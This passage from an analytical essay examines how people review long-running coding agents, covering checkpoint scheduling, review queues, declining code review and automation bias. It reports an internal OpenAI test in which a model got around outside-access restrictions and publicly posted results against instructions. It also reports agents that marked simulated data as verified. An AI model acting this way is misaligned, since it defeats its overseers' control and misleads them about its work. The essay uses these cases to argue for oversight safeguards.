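The fixed cost, a, has the best evidence, though most of it is about programmers returning to their own code. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions. The programmer started coding within a minute in only 10% of them, and made an edit without first looking elsewhere in the code in only 7%. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* puts the usual delay before editing at 10 to 15 minutes. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026),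 citing work by Meyer and colleagues, says it takes 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks.

These delays may overstate a, because programmers spend part of them reading, and some of that time belongs in b. But a review interrupts the engineer twice, because she has to get back into the migration and then back into her own work. If each return takes 15 minutes, a is half an hour and the best episode length rises from 5 hours to about 7. If the two returns together take an hour, which seems possible for a database design, the best length is 10 hours.

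The fixed time per review, a, can probably be reduced. In the laboratory study *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, programmers returned to unfinished work with either their notes or an automatic record of their earlier activity. Those with the automatic record succeeded about twice as often. This result is about success rates, not time, so it doesn't show how far a would fall.

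Interruptions can also make an agent less effective. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared coding agents that worked on a task without a break with agents that switched between unfinished tasks in the same repository. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, the agents that switched resolved fewer tasks, with an average gap of 11.5%. A handoff doesn't have to involve a switch, but a busy company might well give the agent another task while it waits for the engineer.

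A fixed risk of a new fault at each restart would add to the engineer's workload but would not change L*. Shorter episodes would produce more of these faults, but the agent would do proportionally less work on top of each one, so the two effects would cancel.

Data on reading time is much harder to find. Studies of code review often measure the time from the opening of a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval) to its closing. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) uses this measure and reports review times ten times shorter for pull requests by OpenAI's Codex. We can't use that interval to estimate b, because it includes the hours when nobody was reading the code. Not knowing b affects the company's budget more than its schedule, since L* doesn't depend on b.

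### Whether faults come at a steady rate

The formula treats h as constant. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives some support for this, finding that a constant chance of failure per minute of human task time fits METR's data fairly well. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has worked for four hours without failing is less likely to fail in the fifth hour than it was in the first.

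*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such success curves cannot support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in every hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. The agent then completes about 75% of one-hour tasks. If it had the same 25% chance of failure in every hour of every task, it would complete about 10% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 46%, nearly all of them easy. The agent seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though neither failure rate changes.

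Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others of the same length, differences between tasks can account for the shape of the curve. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling failure rate. In METR's older release, comparisons between separate batches of runs pointed to a rate that rises at least part of the time for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they pointed to this for three of five. But none of ten newer models gave a clear result on tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao's reading also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as treating a long task as a short one that continues.

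If the billing company's failure rate rose in proportion to the time since the last handoff, but the number of faults in five hours stayed the same, the best episode length would fall only from 5 hours to 4.5. The change is small because more of the faults would come late in the episode, when the agent has little time left to build on them.

The level of h matters more. The illustrative value of 0.05 is about right for an agent with a 40-hour METR horizon that works three times as fast as a person. OpenAI's estimate that agents complete 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help implies a rate about ten times higher at the same speed, which would put the best length near an hour and a half. That is probably too short, because many failures are obvious at once and the agent may report others itself, so not every failed task leaves a hidden fault.

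The company can't quickly estimate the fault rate from its own records, since the whole migration should produce only about two faults. But it doesn't need a precise figure. If it overestimates the rate fourfold, it will choose episodes of 2.5 hours instead of 5, and the engineer will lose one hour for every 40 hours of agent work.

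## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

So far the billing company has spaced its reviews evenly. This works well if the engineer reads the work from each hour only once. But she may need to reread the design and the scripts at every handoff to judge the newest part, which makes late reviews take longer than early ones. If she has time for only three reviews during the migration, she also has to decide where they will help most.

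### Gaps that never shrink

Luo and Ding treat this as a scheduling problem. An agent builds something in a fixed number of stages, and a person who knows what the result should look like reviews it after some of them. The agent drifts from what she wants as it works, so the expected error in a stage, ρ(r), rises with r, the number of stages since the last review. The next review multiplies that error by a factor κ between 0 and 1. A review after stage s takes her c(s) in effort, which rises with s because she rereads everything from the beginning.

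Three reviews divide the work into four gaps: d₀ stages before the first review, d₁ before the second, d₂ before the third, and d₃ after the last. Let R(d) be ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(d), the error that builds up over a gap of d stages. If the reviews come after stages s₁, s₂ and s₃, the best schedule minimises

κ·[R(d₀) + R(d₁) + R(d₂)] + R(d₃) + c(s₁) + c(s₂) + c(s₃)

The bracket, multiplied by κ, is the error that remains in the reviewed stages. R(d₃) is the error in the stages that nobody reviewed, and the last three terms are the cost of reviewing. Luo and Ding prove that every best schedule satisfies

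d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂

and that the same pattern holds for any number of reviews. The theorem puts no condition on the gap after the last review.

To see why, suppose a gap of four stages comes before a gap of two. If the engineer swaps them, the total error stays the same, but the review between them comes two stages earlier and she has less to read, so the original order can't have been the best one.

### Ten stages and three reviews

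To compute a schedule, Luo and Ding also assume that error grows in proportion to the distance from the last review, ρ(r) = σ²r, and that the cost of a review grows in proportion to the work finished so far, c(s) = λs. The schedule then depends only on κ and the ratio η = λ/σ², which is high when reading is slow or the agent drifts little.

Divide the 40-hour migration into ten four-hour stages, with κ = 0.5 and η = 0.2. The algorithm starts with one stage in each of the first three gaps and none in the last. It then hands out the other seven stages one at a time, always to the gap where an extra stage adds least to the total. In the last gap an extra stage adds d₃ + 1. In the others it adds

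κ(dⱼ + 1) + η(3 − j)

where j is 0, 1 or 2. The factor 3 − j is largest for the first gap because lengthening it delays all three reviews.

| Step | Added by d₀ | Added by d₁ | Added by d₂ | Added by d₃ | Gaps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | **1.0** | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | **1.2** | 2.0 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | **1.4** | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | **1.6** | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
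| 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | **1.7** | 2.0 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | **1.9** | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | **2.0** | 2, 3, 3, 2 |

The reviews fall after stages 2, 5 and 8, or at hours 8, 20 and 32. If rereading is weighted five times as heavily (η = 1), lengthening the first gap by even one stage adds 4. The algorithm places all seven stages in the other gaps, where each adds at most 3, so the first gap doesn't grow. The gaps are then 1, 2, 4 and 3 stages long, with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 7, at hours 4, 12 and 28.

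The exact positions make little difference. With η = 1, the total is 24 for the best schedule and 25.5 for reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, but 40 for reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9. Once η exceeds 6, the best schedule puts one review after each of the first three stages and leaves the last 28 hours of the migration unreviewed. Luo and Ding think it is often sensible to fix the last review at the end of the work. With η = 0.2, that would give reviews after stages 3, 6 and 10.

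In this model, the only reason to review early is to reduce rereading. Luo and Ding prove that if reviews took no effort, the gaps before reviews in the best schedules would differ by at most one stage. The same is true if the engineer reads only what is new, because her total reading then depends only on where the last review falls. With η = 1 and no rereading, reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 are again among the best choices.

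The billing migration probably falls between these cases. The reviewer can check the sample copy in episode 3 without rereading the full inventory, but she may need the design, the scripts and the rewritten programs to judge the invoices in episode 6. The more she can rely on earlier approvals, the closer the best schedule gets to evenly spaced checkpoints.

### What the experiments support

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules, and a sixth with no review, on two ten-stage tasks. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, working from each paper's title and abstract. In the other, it built ten web pages from short instructions. The table gives the average quality out of 10, with standard errors, which indicate how much each average could vary by chance.

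| Reviews after stages | Papers: tokens read | Papers: quality | Web pages: stages read | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

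Three reviews clearly beat none, but among the papers the five reviewed schedules differ by at most 0.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. The late schedule was as good as any other but required three and a half times as much reading as the earliest. The schedules differ more among the web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 beat both bunched schedules by more than a point, but their lead over the nearly even 2, 5, 8 is within the noise. The 2, 5, 8 schedule did better than 1, 4, 9, whose gaps between reviews grow much faster.

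This is good evidence against bunching the reviews on a task like the web pages, but weak evidence for growing gaps. Four of the five schedules satisfy the theorem, so most comparisons don't test it, and Luo and Ding say the experiments inspired the principle. For the web pages, the cost is defined as the sum of the stage numbers, so later reviews automatically add more to it.

Language models, not people, played the agent, the reviewer and the judge. The reviewer could compare the draft with the paper's real related-work section or a full design brief. The billing engineer has no finished migration to compare the agent's work with, and unlike a language model, she may be tired by the third review.

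### Where faults enter

Later work builds on early mistakes, which gives the engineer another reason to review early that the theorem leaves out. Wang and colleagues found that faults enter a failed run at a median of 18% of the way through. In the migration, that would be around hour 7, when the agent is designing the new database. A review at hour 8 could catch such a fault almost immediately. With reviews at hours 4, 12 and 28, the fault would survive for about five hours, because at hour 4 the agent has produced only part of an inventory and the engineer would have no design to check.

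The 18% may overstate how early faults enter. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, but in 34 of the 95 runs a second, independent fault also contributed. An engineer who used up her reviews in the first 12 hours could not catch a fault that entered later. Also, in the 88 runs that had a human label, the AI model that did the annotation placed the fault within one step of that label only 59% of the time.

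Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, manually annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents built on seven models. They also found that failures typically began within the first few steps, and that they often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. These runs averaged about 35 steps, so it isn't clear whether their first few steps correspond to the first hours of a migration or to the first minutes of every episode. If faults cluster at the start of each episode, reviews near the beginning of the project won't catch most of them.

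Wang and colleagues found that in 88% of failed runs whose record held evidence against the error, no agent acted on it. Usually the agent that received the evidence never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs the evidence was already there when the error was made, so even an immediate review could have found it.

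Yet the annotating model labeled human review as able to reach the fault in only 31 of the 95 runs, and never as the most direct remedy. Its count was 70 runs for an independent judge that reads the ignored evidence, and 64 for a written statement of the task's terms, fixed before work began. These are estimates of what might have helped, since nobody reran the agents with the remedies in place. They suggest that the position of a review matters less than whether the reviewer sees the evidence the agent ignored.

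In 13 runs, the fault was present before the work began. In ten of these, a managing agent had given its team a garbled description of the task or a different task. The billing engineer could guard against this by reading the agent's own statement of the task at hour 0, if she is willing to reject it.

### Stopping before what cannot be undone

None of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied changed a shared or outside system, so their results cover failed tasks but not lasting damage. To prevent such damage, a company can require the agent to stop for human review before any action that is irreversible or affects people outside the project, wherever that action falls in the schedule.

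Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checkpoints should come before actions that are hard to reverse, because approval after a payment, a sent message or a changed record is too late to prevent it. They also oppose asking about everything, because constant prompts lead to superficial consent. An agent that works in a web browser should not need permission for every click, but it should stop just before it submits a form whose effects are hard to reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends human review of actions that are new to the system or about which it has low confidence.

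It is hard to tell from public documents how many agent systems follow such a rule. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources. Only six made clear where a checkpoint came relative to the action it was meant to control, while 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use. One person did most of the coding of these sources, and the systems may have controls that their documents don't mention.

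OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where nobody intervened in time. During an internal test, a model built to work for long periods found a better way to train a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posting its method publicly.

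OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a test of a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post and built on it. Even a thorough review at the next handoff could not have made the method secret again.

The company had both an instruction and a technical barrier, and the model got past them. A stop before an irreversible action therefore depends on how well the system prevents the agent from going ahead without approval. One solution is to give the agent no direct way to act on the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. If the billing agent could only place invoices in such an outbox, the engineer could reject them before any customer received one.

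Holding actions back is also safer than redoing rejected work. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which agents sometimes lost the confirmation that an action had succeeded. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action's external effect in 53% of trials. An agent that repeats an episode after a rejection could similarly send the same invoices twice.

The rule also depends on someone recognising the dangerous actions in advance. The billing company would surely list the switch to the live service in episode 7. It might not notice that episode 6, which only compares last month's invoices, could email them to customers if someone had left the mail connection on. OpenAI also points out that every step in a long run can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It responded with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause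 it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

### Using both rules

A company that stopped the agent only before irreversible actions would find ordinary mistakes very late. The decision to store two decimals is easy to reverse, so the agent would run until the live switch, at around hour 31. If each hour of agent work built on the fault adds 0.4 hours to the engineer's repair, as assumed earlier, the repair would take her about nine hours, compared with one at the second handoff.

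*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a way to combine planned and unplanned reviews. The designers set some checkpoints in advance for named actions. The agent can also request a review, and the software that coordinates the agents can trigger one when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The billing company could add its regular handoffs to these. It could also end an episode just before the live switch, so that the engineer can review the whole migration and its test invoices. A per-action prompt might show her only the command that makes the switch.

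Moving a regular review to before a dangerous action adds little to the total in Luo and Ding's model. With η = 0.2, the last of the three reviews comes at hour 32, one hour after the switch. If the engineer has to hold it after stage 7 instead, at hour 28, the best places for the other two are after stages 2 and 4. The total then rises about 8%, from 13.5 to 14.6. It gives no extra weight to customers receiving wrong invoices.

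The new schedule leaves the last 12 hours without a review, and in that time the agent shuts down the old database. The engineer could add a fourth review before the shutdown, or the company could keep the old database for a few months so she could go back to it if the first live invoices were wrong.

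## What happens when agents produce faster than people can review

So far the engineer has supervised one agent. She spends half an hour reviewing each five-hour episode, with 15 minutes to get ready and 15 to read, so one agent takes 10% of her time. Ten agents would fill all of her time, but because handoffs arrive at irregular intervals, the review queue would become a problem well before she had ten.

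### One engineer, several agents

Suppose eight agents work on eight separate migrations. Together they finish 1.6 episodes an hour, and she can review two an hour, so she is busy 80% of the time. In the simplest queue model, the average time from handoff to verdict is

1 / (reviews she can do per hour − handoffs per hour)

With eight agents this is 1/(2 − 1.6), or 2.5 hours, made up of two hours of waiting and half an hour of review. With nine agents it is 5 hours. With ten, work arrives on average as fast as she can review it, and the queue grows without limit because she has no spare capacity to make up for the time when she had nothing to review.

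The model assumes that handoffs arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that the agents never pause. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any amount of variation in review times:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of her time she spends reviewing, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The first factor is 4 when she is busy 80% of the time and 9 at 90%. The simplest model sets c² to 1. If every review took exactly half an hour, c² would be 0 and the two-hour wait would fall to one hour. If nine reviews in ten took 15 minutes and the tenth took 2¾ hours, the average would still be half an hour, but the wait would rise to 3¼ hours.

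Bartolucci and Vivo argue that work with AI tends towards this uneven pattern, because most drafts need only a quick check while a few need time-consuming repairs later. The average time per item can then fall even as the queue gets longer. The engineer could shorten the average wait by doing the quick reviews first, if she knew which ones they were. But *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found that information available when a pull request is opened only modestly predicts how many comments it will attract or how long it will take to merge.

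Eight agents are too many if she also does the repairs. On the earlier figures, reviewing and repairing each 40-hour migration takes her six hours if she catches every fault, so seven agents would overload her. If she catches only half the faults, the work takes ten hours per migration, and four agents use up all her time.

The model also assumes that the reviewer works whenever the agents do. If they run day and night but she reviews for only eight hours a day, three agents fill 90% of her working day.

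### When agents stop and wait

At a real checkpoint, agents do pause. While they wait they hand over nothing new, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. With the same random review times, the two arrangements compare like this:

| Agents | Never pause: engineer busy | Never pause: hours to verdict | Stop and wait: engineer busy | Stop and wait: hours to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
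| 8 | 80% | 2.5 | 66% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 5 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 100% | no limit | 79% | 1.4 |
| 15 | overloaded | no limit | 96% | 2.8 |
| 20 | overloaded | no limit | nearly 100% | 5.0 |

With 20 agents, each one waits about as long as it works, so the company gets no more reviewed work than it would from ten agents that never had to wait. A strict checkpoint keeps the engineer's queue from growing without limit, but a manager who sees half the agents idle has an obvious reason to loosen the checkpoint.

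The company could let agents do other work while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available, and an agent with a question pending can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The billing agent could draft some documentation while its database design awaits approval, but most of the later episodes depend on that design. If it went ahead with the copying scripts anyway, a 2.5-hour delay would increase the work built on an average fault from 2.5 hours to 5, even if the reviewer missed nothing. If it switched to another migration, handoffs would keep arriving and the queue could again grow without limit.

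### Four ways out

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general constraint that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewing time available. An organisation at this limit can let work wait, add reviewers, review less closely, or skip some reviews.

When agents produce work faster than people can review it, the checkpoint stays intact only if the agents wait or the organisation adds reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations set a maximum review load for each reviewer. Above that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. But hiring and training people takes time, while a company can start another agent almost at once.

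Review can become quicker and less thorough without anyone deciding that it should. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that quicker review can be rational for someone trying to save time. Every extra minute on one item delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, the best rule is to check only the riskier items and spend less time on each. Their model measures the harm of a missed error by the time people later spend fixing it. A company that also cares what happens to its customers in the meantime has reason to check more than this rule suggests.

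### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

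Developers who adopted AI early were already much more productive than the others, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they first used AI, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

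Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use, with about 12% coming at first use and the rest building up over months. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

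Reviewing changed much more than the target would suggest:

| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
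| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company responded in all four ways at once. More people reviewed pull requests, but each reviewer's load still doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the share of pull requests that had no human review by the total volume suggests that their number rose about ninefold.

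Pull requests also took longer to merge. After adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. Across the company, at the 2025 peak, one merged pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merging. That figure later fell, but among pull requests that got a human review with comments, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

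The overall delay fell because fewer pull requests joined the slow queue. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, and that reviewers did not get faster.

Unlike in the billing example, the company's developers could keep opening pull requests no matter how many were already waiting, so the reviewers' capacity didn't limit their output. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the researchers regard its productivity gain as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

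### Review rates on GitHub

Public code shows some of the same pressure. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI researchers to find out whether they understand the work they have accepted. To see how closely people review such work now, they examined 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

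About 80% of merged pull requests without detectable AI use had a review from someone other than the author, roughly the same as in early 2024. For those with detectable AI use, the monthly rate was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

This gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In April 2026, for example, the rates were 78.5% without AI and 70.4% with it when every pull request counted equally, but 77.5% and 78.0% when repositories were weighted by core contributors. The lower rate therefore seems to come from repositories with many AI pull requests for the size of their teams. This fits overloaded reviewers better than a general habit of letting AI code through, although the data can't establish the cause.

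Human review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their rate fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell less, to a median of 40%. Such accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in spring 2026. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some may use ordinary automation without AI.

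Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be reading less attentively, but the line count includes generated files, which people have little reason to discuss. The median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, so reviewers may be writing as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Similarly, the median reviewer in the study by He and colleagues continued to comment on three pull requests a month.

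The researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end. Some tools leave no trace, so some of the pull requests classed as human were probably written with AI. This makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable than the decline in both.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Respondents were more than three times as likely to agree as to disagree that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

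Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. This happened more often than before AI for 47% and less often for 19%. Pressure to go faster had also increased. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." There was less evidence that reviews were being skipped. Respondents reported no clear change in how often pull requests they wanted to review were merged without them, although they may not have noticed every case.

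Some teams had chosen safer responses. 31% of respondents had assigned more people or hours to review or seen it done, and 18% knew of limits on the size or complexity of a pull request. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At half an hour per handoff, two agents working 40-hour weeks would require eight hours of review a week.

Reviewers who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are most likely to turn to it. Yet 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had improved their speed. These are self-reports from the 9% of people who responded, and the interviewees were mostly chosen for their heavy review loads.

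Reviewers can also refuse work before they spend much time on it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Most respondents did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a pull request. They were more likely to postpone, reassign or reject one that lacked a clear rationale, convincing tests or someone who would answer for it later. Open-source projects need such rules because anyone can send them code, whereas the billing company can run fewer agents.

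### Whether quality held up

As human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That share should have risen if less review had let many more faults through. The share of proposals that developers merged declined only from 91% to 85%. Relative to new features, bug fixes by the same author were also no more likely after an AI-written pull request than after other work. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may also have lost little by skipping some reviews, since reviewers had previously approved more than half of the human-reviewed pull requests without a comment.

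These measures could easily miss a smaller loss, as the researchers acknowledge. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the standard for merging has changed. The reversal rate can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows quickly, even though the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40%. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

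The comparison of follow-up fixes is weaker than it looks. People were about equally likely to review AI-written pull requests and others, so the effects of a general decline in review would mostly cancel out in the comparison. About 45% of pull requests had a follow-up fix within a week, so a modest increase would also be hard to see. The reported difference was 0.3 percentage points, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way. The result is therefore consistent with one extra fix for every 50 AI-written pull requests.

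The evidence makes an immediate collapse in quality unlikely at this company. It does much less to rule out faults like the billing system's missing decimals, which break no tests and might go unnoticed for months. Finding such faults would require records of customer complaints and incidents, separated by whether a person had reviewed the change that caused them.

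## Why reviewers approve without looking

Reviewers approve some work unread because they are overloaded, but they also do it when they have plenty of time. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving work without an examination that could have led to a rejection. Suppose the billing engineer has a free afternoon when the database design arrives from episode 2. The agent reports that every old field has a place in the new database. She approves the design without opening the field definitions, which are one click away and would show her that amounts of money have lost two decimal places.

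A reviewer who approves without looking may have believed the agent's report, been on her sixth review of the day, seen so many sound handoffs that she expected nothing wrong, or clicked out of habit. The approval log looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Alberdi (2009) criticises the term "over-reliance" because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

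### Believing the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment she published with two colleagues in 1999, in which eighty students took simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

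Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, though the correct reading was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and a wrongly followed instruction a commission error. The billing engineer would make an omission error if she overlooked the decimals because the agent hadn't listed them as a problem. She would make a commission error if she approved the live switch because the agent said the test invoices were correct, even though the differences were in front of her.

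The students underestimated the aid, which was right about 94% of the time. On average, they put the figure at about 82%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A reviewer can therefore do better overall with an agent's summary and still be much worse at catching the faults it leaves out.

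Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flights, they had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka told the magazine that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also suspected that people try less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and tend to treat computers as authorities.

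Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, though that person also had multiplication problems to do. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

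In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents. They cite work on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Either shortcut would lead a reviewer to approve the billing design, because the plan never mentioned decimals and no test checks for fractions of a cent. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as an engineer does by reading the agent's summary first.

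### Losing attention over time

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped a double step, and they had to report each jump.

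Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, and at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that interruptions and feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. One group of volunteers improved sharply after a telephone message, an hour in, encouraged them to try harder, but the paper counts that call as an interruption. A break between reviews is probably more useful than a memo asking engineers to review more carefully.

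Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one when they are unsure, or they may stop looking for a while. One group reanalysed a large set of data that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and found evidence for lapses of attention instead. The difference matters for review, since a clear rule about when to reject would help an engineer who notices the two decimals but lets them pass because she isn't quite sure, and wouldn't help one who has stopped reading.

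Mackworth's task is more like watching an agent's commands scroll past than reading a design. The billing engineer takes half an hour to review a single handoff, and she can look at any part of it again. Nine handoffs in a row would take four and a half hours, and by the end she would be more like the radar operators.

### Expecting to find nothing

People also miss things because those things are rare, even when the people looking are fresh and have unlimited time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these misses from those in vigilance experiments, where the signals vanish, because an X-ray image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it.

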